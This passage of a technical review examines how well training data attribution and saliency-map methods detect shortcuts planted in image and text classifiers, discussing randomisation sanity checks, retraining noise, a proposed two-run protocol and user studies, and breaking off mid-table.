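Every test ship in this series carried the square, so the square mattered to every ship prediction that the maps explained. The map for the sheep also marked the square, although the sheep had none. A map that marks the square regardless of the test input would produce both results.

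### Ratings, word overlap and question forms

Four years earlier, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* used shortcuts to test explanations of text classifiers. In the main experiments, Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied shortcuts that were already in the datasets rather than planting their own. They changed the test texts to check whether the model used these shortcuts.

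Some film reviews on IMDB include a rating such as 8/10, so a classifier can predict whether the review is positive from the rating alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions. Replacing it with 10 minus the rating changed 34 per cent, and giving positive reviews a rating of 1 and negative ones a 10 changed 38 per cent.

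Another shortcut occurs in natural language inference, where a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Models often predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. For instance, they may predict that a banker in a tall building must be a tall banker. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first, so marking words in the test pair could not reveal the pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore checked whether the top-ranked word in a training pair occurred in both of its sentences.

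| Method | Reviews with a rating among the top five words | Training pairs whose top word is in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Feature attribution, input gradient | 64% | – |
| Feature attribution, Integrated Gradients | 78% | – |
| Influential examples alone (RelatIF) | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF with input gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF with Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
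| RelatIF with a word classifier | 48% | – |
| Feature similarity with input gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Feature similarity with Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Feature similarity with a word classifier | 99% | – |

The combinations did best on both tasks, though two of the six found ratings less often than either kind of feature attribution. Influential examples scored zero because of how Pezeshkpour and colleagues turned whole reviews into a list of words. They gave every word in a review equal weight, so the list, sorted by frequency, filled up with common words.

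The comparison with feature attribution is also uneven. Feature attribution had to find the rating among the words of one test review. The gradient combinations took the top word from each of about 1,000 training reviews (the most and least influential tenths) and sorted these words by frequency. Any number from 1 to 10 counted as a success, whether or not it matched the rating in the test review. If a rating is the top word in many training reviews, the same list could count as a success for all 100 test reviews. Testing reviews without a rating would show whether the numbers then disappear from the list.

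The right answer is also not certain for every review. The most drastic change to the rating left 62 per cent of predictions the same, so in many reviews the rating was at most one reason among several. A method that finds a rating for 99 per cent of the reviews may overstate the rating's role in some of them.

For word overlap, most of the success may come from retrieval, because marking words raised the RelatIF result by only 6 to 8 percentage points from the 32 per cent for whole examples. The results with feature similarity are much higher, but there is no figure for feature similarity alone, so it could be retrieving pairs in which most words overlap anyway.

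Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported. They read the influential training tweets for a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets and found no pattern. They then added up the marked words over misclassified test tweets, excluding words on a list of hate-speech terms. The combined method returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is", and feature attribution returned ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&".

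To check these words, they masked each one in the test tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed 33.3 per cent of predictions and masking "trash" changed 5.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random word. On average, masking a word from the combined method changed about 14 per cent of predictions, and masking one from feature attribution changed about 11 per cent. Without "white", the average for the combined method falls to about 10 per cent, so the check hardly favours either method. It also doesn't show that the model learned to use these words from the training tweets in which the combined method had marked them.

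The last case concerns yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. For misclassified questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the attribution method tended to retrieve training questions of that form. In half of the test questions containing "same", that word was among the ten that best separated the most influential training examples from the least influential. The explanations therefore varied with the form of the test question, just as gradients in language models vary with the format of the answer.

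Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked this by rewording the questions. Asking whether X and Y are the same should never change the answer, but it changed 10 per cent of the predictions. Asking whether X is different from Y should always change the answer, but it changed only 23 per cent of them. The first result supports the idea that the model depends on the form of the question. The second shows that the model often ignores the difference between "same" and "different", which is a fault but not evidence for this shortcut.

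All of these searches need test examples that bring out the shortcut, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their approach.

### Shortcut scores for whole examples

Yolcu and colleagues also used a planted shortcut in their comparison of nine attribution methods. They added a small box or a frame to some training images of one class and retrained the network. They then added the same mark to images of other classes and kept the ones the network now assigned to the first class. For each image they kept, an attribution method should rank the altered training images first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 only if every altered image ranks above all the others.

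Yolcu and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They report a perfect score for their own method, DualXDA, a score of 0.2 for representer values, and almost complete failure for the other methods, including Grad-Cos, which had retrieved the patched sheep for Bacha and George. The severe compression of the gradients may again be part of the reason. This test is also harder, because Bacha and George needed only a few patched images at the top of the list, while this score requires all of them.

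The results for DualXDA depend strongly on the penalty $C$. On handwritten digits it failed at three settings between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$, but scored perfectly at $10^{-9}$. The formulas suggest why. A network that relies on the box fits the altered training images easily, so with a larger penalty many of them clear the margin and receive no weight. With a tiny penalty, the weights of the support vector machine stay so small that practically every training image falls short of the margin. All images of the shortcut class then have the same weight $\lambda_{ic}=C$, and their score becomes

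$$C\,(f_i\cdot f_*),$$

which ranks them by the similarity of their features to those of the test image. The perfect score therefore probably reflects plain feature similarity within the predicted class. Representer values give well-fitted examples small weights, which would explain their low score.

As in the CIFAR-10 series, every test image carried the shortcut. A method that ranked the altered training images first for every test input assigned to the class, whether or not the input carried the shortcut, would therefore also score 1. Testing on unaltered images of the same class would reveal this, because the altered training images should not fill the top of the list for those inputs.

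### When the user does not know the shortcut

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, but Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. For each task, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in a single class. They then compared the explanations from a model that relied on the planted feature with those from a normal model.

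The table gives their results for heatmaps on hand X-rays with the tag. The scores measure visual similarity, and identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that passes back only positive values.

| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
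|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps marked it both for the model that relied on it and for a normal model that ignored it. With the dog breeds, the input gradient even scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the one with the shortcut (0.71). The heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background in every comparison.

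These false alarms could also affect training maps, because a heatmap may mark a red square for its sharp edges and striking colour even if the network doesn't use it. Bacha and George's network trained without patched dogs cannot rule this out, because its training images contained no squares. A better control would put the square on the same share of images in each of the three classes, so that it doesn't help predict the class, and measure how often the training maps still mark it.

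The scores for untagged images are harder to interpret. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the heatmaps from the two models looked quite different, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user to the shortcut. The difference is evidence of the shortcut only if the heatmaps of two normal models trained from different random starts would be more similar than this.

Concept methods measure how strongly a class depends on a property the user chooses, such as the shape of the wrist bones. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the methods detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. They produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for the two models did not differ significantly.

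To attribute predictions to whole training examples, Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence functions on a simpler linear model that imitated the network. When the test image had the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images also had it for a model that relied on the feature than for one that did not. This was true even for the blur. When the test image lacked the feature, they found no significant difference between the two models. They advise users to choose a test input that contains the suspected shortcut.

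Their comparison counted only how many of the top-ranked training images belonged to the test image's class, so it would miss a change from untagged to tagged X-rays of the same class, which a person might notice at once. It also didn't include training maps, which could have marked the tag. The patched sheep show that training images can reveal a shortcut even if the test image lacks it, although Bacha and George knew about the square beforehand.

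In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one of its trials, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, where perfect heatmaps scored 1. The paper instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model being explained relied on a shortcut. For each shortcut, the team trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing. A classifier accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the explanations contained no usable information.

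The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes collections. The influential examples came from TracIn and the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. The columns headed "unrelated" cover test images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to other classes.

| Collection and shortcut | Influential examples, all images | Influential examples, unrelated | Heatmaps, all images | Heatmaps, unrelated |
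|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Explanations thus contain information about a shortcut that is absent from the test image. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see this information. Someone with a single suspect network couldn't use this classifier either, because it needs explanations from many other models with and without the same shortcut.

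Cardozo and colleagues also built an ideal explainer by hand, which returned training examples with the shortcut only for test images that involved it. For unrelated images, the classifier then did no better than chance. With real influential examples, its accuracy was 0.62 to 0.86, so the shortcut affected explanations even of predictions that had no obvious connection to it. This could be because some training examples rank highly whatever the test input. It could also be because learning a shortcut changes how a network processes every image, in which case even a perfectly test-dependent explanation would change. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

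### Test inputs that do not involve the patch

A planted shortcut can test whether a training map depends on the test input if some test inputs don't involve the shortcut. For example, a training photograph might show a dog with a square in the corner. If the network mistakes a ship for a dog because the ship's picture also has a square, the map of the training photograph should mark the square. If the network recognises a dog without a square by its appearance, the map should mark the animal and not the square. A saliency map of the training photograph's own "dog" score would be the same in both cases.

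Even this comparison can mislead with Grad-Cos. Consider a linear classifier for dogs and ships with two features, the dog's appearance and the square. The training dog with the square is $(1,1)$, the test dog without it is $(1,0)$, and the test ship with the square is $(0,1)$. For the test dog, the gradient of the Grad-Cos score is $(0.35,-0.35)$, as in the earlier example. The ship has a different label from the training dog, which reverses the sign of the score, so the gradient is again $(0.35,-0.35)$. The two maps are identical, and both are correct, because a stronger square would make the training image less helpful to the test dog and more harmful to the ship.

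The same reasoning applies to the misclassified sheep. The test sheep had no square, so the square on the training sheep probably made the two photographs less similar to the network and lowered the score. If so, the map marked the square because it reduced the training image's influence, not because it caused that influence. The sign of the map inside the square would show whether this is correct.

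DualXDA divides the score among the features that the two images share. When it explains the class "dog" in this example, it gives all of the credit to the animal if the test image is the dog, and to the square if it is the ship. In a real network, this would happen only if the last layer had separate features for the square.

Two shortcuts on the same training image would make a better test. Suppose that some training images of dogs have a red square, some a blue one and some both, so that the network learns to use either. We could then paste a red square onto one copy of a test photograph of a ship and a blue square onto another. If the network calls both copies dogs, they have the same label and predicted class. For a training dog with both squares, an own-output map would mark both squares for either copy, while a test-dependent map should distinguish between the squares. In a linear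 model with the features $(\text{dog},\text{red},\text{blue})$, the Grad-Cos gradient at $(1,1,1)$ is $(0.19,-0.38,0.19)$ for the ship with the red square. For the ship with the blue square, the last two values swap, so the maps differ even if they show only absolute values.

The squares should also change position from image to image. In Bacha and George's experiments, the square was always in the same corner, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for patterns across a dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), for example, divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to the model, and compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that pooling heatmaps over a dataset can hide shortcuts that move or occur in only some images. Training maps are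 drawn for one pair of images at a time, so they should be able to find a moving square, but experiments with the square in a fixed corner do not test this.

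## Checks with randomised models and repeated training

The training maps of one photograph can differ between two test inputs for reasons unrelated to how the network learned from that photograph. The maps may reflect only the images, not the model. For example, a method that outlined every object in the training image and brightened those that resemble the test image would produce different maps for different test inputs even if the network had learned nothing. The difference may also be noise from a single training run, if training the same network again changes the map as much as changing the test input does.

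### Saliency maps from random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests for the first problem. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values and redrew the saliency map. A map that stays the same can't show what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the top down, and also one at a time.

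In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation contains no information about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

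Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised.

The results for Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the map's absolute values still correlated with those of the original map. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

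This happens because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values. For example, an image might have four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the zeros are black background. Two random gradients, (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.2, 0.9, −0.7, 0.4), then give the maps (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.7, 0.4). Both maps are nonzero only on the object, although their signs are opposite and neither gradient contains information about the object.

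Plain gradients can also trace outlines. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The derivative $J(x)$ in a training map depends on the same on-off pattern, so a clear outline of a dog in the map is weak evidence that the network learned from the dog.

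### Why a good map can fail and a noisy one can pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared randomisation tests with a test that replaces image regions with blurred copies and checks whether the output changes most for the regions marked on the attribution map. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients on the blurring test, but worse on the randomisation test.

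SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between two maps, contains their covariance, which is zero on average when the maps are independent noise. A method that returns random speckle therefore gets an almost perfect score on the randomisation test, because its map changes completely when the weights do. Input gradients are also speckled, which may partly explain their success.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If we write the network as $g(\phi(x))$ and randomise only $g$, any pixel that doesn't affect $\phi(x)$ can't affect the output, whatever the new weights are. A correct map should leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this with VGG-16 by randomising everything above the twelfth layer. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the lake behind it mostly blank.

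Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed little, so its explanation should have changed little as well.

Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation check once the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, and other work in which whether it passed depended on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the randomisation technique.

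A map that stays the same when every weight is random still fails the check. But ranking methods by how much their maps change is unsound, because it favours methods with noisy maps. This matters for DualXDA, whose training maps use LRP. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird is still recognisable after several blocks of layers are randomised. DualXDA's training maps would probably also stay recognisable, and this could be partly justified because the lower layers keep their trained weights.

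### Rankings from a random network

Hanawa and colleagues adapted the test to training data attribution. For each of 500 test inputs, they ranked the training examples with a trained network and again with a randomly initialised one, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near zero counts as a pass. They repeated the procedure ten times on each of six datasets of images, text and tables.

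All five gradient-based scores, including influence functions, RelatIF and Grad-Cos, passed the check with randomised models, as did the distance and the cosine between last-layer features. Scores computed from raw pixels failed with a correlation of exactly 1, since they don't involve the network. Similarities over all hidden layers and dot products of features also failed, because some of their correlations exceeded 0.7 on handwritten digits and on a table of vehicle measurements. A plausible reason is that a digit with thick strokes produces large activations in almost any network.

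A method can pass the randomised-model test even if its ranking does not depend on the test input. Influence functions and the plain dot product both passed, although they tend to rank the same few training images with large gradients highly. The model's weights determine which images have large gradients, so randomising the weights can completely change a list that is identical for every test input.

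### The same test for a training map

Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos partly because it had passed this test. But the test covers only the ranking, which may change when the weights are randomised even if the maps still highlight the same edges. Bacha and George cite the 2018 warning about saliency maps but report no randomised-network test of their own maps, and no other published study seems to have run one on maps of this kind.

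Such a test would have to use the same pair of images for both networks. A random network would usually retrieve a different training image, and comparing maps of two different photographs would be uninformative. The labels should also stay the same, because the random network would predict another class for many test inputs, and that alone could change the test gradient. It would be best to randomise the whole network, compare signed values, and report how similar two maps from the same trained network are when only the SmoothGrad noise differs. Without that last comparison, a very noisy map would appear to pass.

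A second control, which follows from the formula for the map, randomises only the test gradient. For the dot-product score, the map's value at pixel $p$ is $J_p\cdot g(z_*)$, where $J_p$ is the column of $J(x)$ for that pixel. If we replace $g(z_*)$ with a vector $v$ of independent random numbers with variance 1, then

$$\operatorname{sd}(J_p\cdot v)=\lVert J_p\rVert .$$

Pixels with long columns will therefore tend to be bright whatever the test input is, and their lengths depend only on the training image and the network. If the map for a real test photograph looks like the average brightness over many random vectors, it contains little information about that photograph. This control needs no retraining, because it uses the same double backpropagation with a different vector.

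The closest published test is in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which uses maps to explain the distance between a network's representations of two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. The test randomised part or all of the network in twelve ways. Eleven of the resulting maps had correlations between −0.18 and 0.30 with the original map, and the other, made after randomising the fourth layer alone, had a correlation of 0.92. These maps therefore depend on the model for the most part. However, the test didn't replace the second input, and the maps don't measure what a network learned from a training example.

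### Rankings from repeated training

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured noise by retraining small networks on the same data. The networks distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, or the letters A and B. Each comparison varied only the initial weights, the order of the training data or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 test inputs, they compared the influence scores of all training examples between runs.

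The table gives their results for the digits, with 1,000 training images. Each overlap is the percentage of the top tenth of training examples that two runs had in common, and chance alone would give 10 per cent. Leave-one-out is the actual change in test loss after retraining without an example.

| Method | Spearman correlation, new initial weights | Overlap, new initial weights | Overlap, new data order | Overlap, new batch size |
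|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| TracIn, from saved states | 0.83 | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Representer values | 0.91 | 62% | 84% | 80% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 82% | 76% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 55% | 71% | 72% |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive, which is plainly true of the first two. Slightly altering the constant added to the Hessian also changed influence functions a lot. The rank correlations for the other methods are high, but high values are easy to reach with two classes. If every training example with the test input's label ranks above every example with the other label, and the order within each class is random, the Spearman correlation is 0.75, but the top tenths overlap by only 20 per cent.

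By this standard, Grad-Cos retains some information beyond the class from run to run, but much less than one might expect from its correlation of 0.87. On the letters, its correlation was 0.82 but its overlap was only 35 per cent. Retraining from new initial weights would therefore replace about two thirds of the training examples in the top tenth, and could easily change the training images that a user sees with their maps.

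Stability also doesn't imply accuracy. Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted poisoned training examples and checked how well each method found them. The most stable methods, representer values and the two gradient similarities, did worst. Averaging scores across several networks improved the results, and averaged TracIn did best. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend using these averages instead of scores from a single network.

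### Influence as a random quantity

An average does not show how much the scores vary around it. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treated the influence of a training example as a random variable with a mean and a variance over training runs. For each training example, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five saved states of each. They tested whether its mean influence on each test input differed from zero.

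They kept the datasets small so that they could examine every pair: 150 training images of three digits with 900 test images, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. The table shows the average p-values, where a high value means that noise dominates.

| Method | Digits, new initial weights | Digits, new batches | CIFAR-10, new initial weights | CIFAR-10, new batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
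| Leave-one-out | 0.331 | 0.025 | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| Influence functions | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.363 | 0.000 | 0.587 | 0.517 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.236 |

New initial weights caused more noise than new batches. Larger networks also had more noise. With the initial weights fixed, the leave-one-out value for digits rose from 0.025 in the smallest network to 0.786 in a vision transformer.

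The individual p-values should be interpreted cautiously, and the comparison between methods is more useful. If no training example had any influence, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so 0.692 is too high. The test also assumes that all 2,500 pairings of 50 saved networks with 50 others are independent, but they are not.

Grad-Cos stands out as far more stable than the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to estimate, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as overconfidence. The class labels probably contribute to the stability, because they strongly affect the sign of the cosine in every training run. The test would then detect a consistent effect of the label even if nothing about the individual photograph was consistent.

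They found few pairs of training and test images with a stable influence, and they advise researchers to trust attribution only for those pairs. Finding them takes repeated training, which is impractical for most users of large networks. Kreer and colleagues' sampling method avoids repeated training, but it uses only networks close to one trained network, so it doesn't show what a run from different initial weights would have learned.

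### Predicting the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further and predict the distribution of outputs across training runs. Training repeatedly on the same dataset produces different networks, so removing an example changes this distribution and may shift its mean, increase its spread, or do both. The paper compares whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

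Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a reason why influence functions can work for neural networks, whose loss has many minima. Unrolled differentiation follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final parameters would respond if one example counted for less. They prove that, under certain conditions, this response approaches the influence function as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum.

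In the main experiment on noise, researchers used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They removed each of four training examples in turn and retrained with 500 random seeds. For individual networks, the predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated. When they averaged over seeds first, the correlation rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds.

This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between the average estimates and the average leave-one-out effects. They averaged over ten runs, and averaging over 500 instead reduces the noise by a factor of about seven. But only four examples were removed, and the prediction came from unrolled differentiation rather than the influence functions or Grad-Cos scores that people normally use.

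Averaging influence over training runs helped on a larger task too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, used influence functions to choose 5,000 training images to remove, and retrained with the same seeds. Accuracy improved more when they removed the same images for all ten networks, chosen by average influence, than when they chose images separately for each network. If influence functions described each run accurately, choosing separately should have worked at least as well.

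However, the mean doesn't capture every effect of removing training data. In two small experiments, they ranked 20 random parts of the training data by the effect of removing them. The two parts whose removal most changed the mean overlapped with the top two by Wasserstein distance by an average of 47 per cent in one experiment and 54 per cent in the other. Their overlap with the top two by change in variance was 8 and 11 per cent, about what chance would give. Averaging training maps over runs could similarly hide a training image that mainly makes a prediction less consistent.

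An average over runs also does not explain a prediction by one particular network, which is what a training map is meant to do. Someone may want to know why this network classified a sheep as a dog, when a network from another run might have classified the sheep correctly.

### Two test inputs and two training runs

We can combine these checks into a protocol for training maps. We choose one training photograph and two test photographs, A and B, of the same class. We train the network twice on the same data, with different initial weights and data order, and use each network to draw the map of the training photograph for each test photograph. This gives four maps, $M_A^1$, $M_B^1$, $M_A^2$ and $M_B^2$, where the superscript indicates the run.

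Next, correlate each map from the first run with each map from the second. The four correlations below are invented for illustration.

| Invented correlations | Run 2, test photograph A | Run 2, test photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, test photograph A | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Run 1, test photograph B | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The maps for the same test photograph have an average correlation of 0.67, and those for different test photographs have an average of 0.53. The test photograph gets credit only for the difference:

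$$D=\tfrac12(0.70+0.64)-\tfrac12(0.55+0.51)=0.14.$$

Retraining alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. Changing the test photograph as well lowers it by another 0.14. Every correlation in the table is between two different runs, so variation between runs affects all of them and could produce the 0.14 difference alone only by chance.

Comparing A with B within a single run would be less informative. Both maps would reflect the quirks of the same network, making them more alike, and any difference between them might not recur in another run.

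The protocol gives the right answer in two simple cases. An own-output map is the same for A and B within each run, so all four correlations are equal and $D$ is zero. Independent noise gives four correlations near zero, so $D$ is also about zero.

But a map that merely copied the test photograph would score very well. Repeating the calculation with two untrained networks can detect this. Their maps also depend on the test photograph through its gradient, so $D$ need not be zero. If $D$ is as large as in the trained networks, and the trained and untrained maps for the same photograph look alike, the dependence probably comes from the images and the network's design, not from anything the network learned.

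Both networks should predict the same class for A and B, since otherwise the maps explain different predictions. The training runs should also be independent. Bacha and George fine-tuned a network that already had weights from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and two fine-tuning runs from the same weights would agree more than two runs from scratch. A single value of 0.14 could also be due to chance. Ten training runs give 45 pairs of runs, and comparing them on many pairs of test photographs would show how often $D$ is positive. Some pairs share a run, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole runs.

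A map that depends on the test input can still have a low $D$. Two networks may learn to recognise dogs by different features, and their correct maps should then differ. One network might distinguish between A and B in a way that the other does not, and that distinction would add little to $D$. To study one particular network, it is better to swap the maps of A and B and measure the effect on each test loss, because this doesn't require a second network to have learned the same thing.

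## Studies of what people learn from these explanations

People can misread a correct attribution to training data or be convinced by a wrong one. Poché and colleagues report that user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction is harmful, so studies also have to measure whether people draw the right conclusions.

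### Looking for planted words

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to find words planted in film reviews. The words were neutral adjectives such as "cinematic", common first names, or pronouns (male in positive reviews and female in negative ones). The planted words predicted the label in the training reviews but not in the test reviews.

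Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and a different type of planted word. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong. Students could also enter their own texts to see how the classifier labelled them.

| Explanation | Planted words found | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, no marks | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
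| Test review with marked words | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with marked words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Without marks, almost nobody succeeded. One student finding two of six words and the other eight finding none would give the 3.7 per cent. Most students gave up early, which is understandable with ten sets of long reviews to read.

The advantage of marked training reviews over a marked test review is much less certain. There were only nine students, so the gap of 15 percentage points could come from one or two of them finding every word instead of none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no margin of error.

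The study also paired explanations with word types at random, and some types may be easier to spot than others. If each student's pairing was drawn independently, the chance that every explanation was paired with every word type exactly three times is below 1 per cent. In about 14 per cent of such studies, a given explanation would be paired with a given type no more than once. A fixed rotation would have prevented this imbalance.

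The marked training reviews also led to the most queries. The marks may have suggested more words to try, and people may then have used the queries to find the right ones. Giving everyone the same number of queries would show how much the marks contribute by themselves.

The study doesn't test whether the marks need to depend on the test review. The same few planted words misled the classifier throughout a task, so marks that stayed the same for every test review might have worked just as well.

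### Judging a model from whole training images

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only some participants were told that shortcuts might be present. The table gives the median answers.

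| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Influential training images, which again had no marks, lowered the median for the shortcut model from 4 to 3. The median for the normal model was also 3, so people became more hesitant without telling the two models apart. The only people who clearly rejected the shortcut model were those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores.

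Whole images can help with other tasks. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who judged a program that drives a car in a video game. One group saw typical images for each of the program's actions, and the other got no explanation. The images helped people anticipate when the car would fail but did not raise their overall confidence.

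### Boxes on matching regions

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) drew a box around the most important region of a test image and another around a similar region in a training image. To place the second box, they searched the 50 nearest training images for the region whose features were closest to those in the first box, considering only regions important to the network. The box on a training image can therefore move when the test image changes.

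In one study, 163 people saw 24 images that a network had misclassified, mixed with eight that it had classified correctly, and rated how far they agreed that the label was correct. Each person saw half of the misclassified images with boxes and half without, and the half with boxes for one group was the half without for the other.

The first reported difference is between the two sets when both had boxes. Set B had an average rating of 1.93 and set A had 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 5. We can learn little about the boxes from this difference, because both sets had them and the pictures differed.

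A later analysis compared ratings with and without boxes for four pictures in set B whose wrong labels people had found fairly plausible. Boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-sided test, equivalent to about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Kenny and colleagues also chose these pictures after seeing the ratings, so a new study is needed to confirm the effect.

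Even if the effect is real, its meaning is debatable. In one example, the network labelled a pie decorated with lemons "lemon", and the boxes marked the lemon in each image. Kenny and colleagues argue that people rightly became more lenient once they saw what the network had responded to. That is reasonable for this picture, but ratings could also rise because the boxes made a bad label look well supported. The box on the pie might also have raised the ratings without any training image.

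A larger study measured whether people's answers were right. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare a test image with training images patch by patch. The classifiers rank the training images by the five best-matching pairs of patches and predict the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of those training images, with boxes around the matching patches that the classifier used to rank them.

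The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method and dataset. Each judged whether 30 predictions were correct, and about half were wrong. Some participants saw the same training images without the boxes.

| Explanation | Correct answers, everyday objects and animals | Correct answers, bird species |
|---|---|---|
| EMD-Corr, without boxes | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
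| CHM-Corr, without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |
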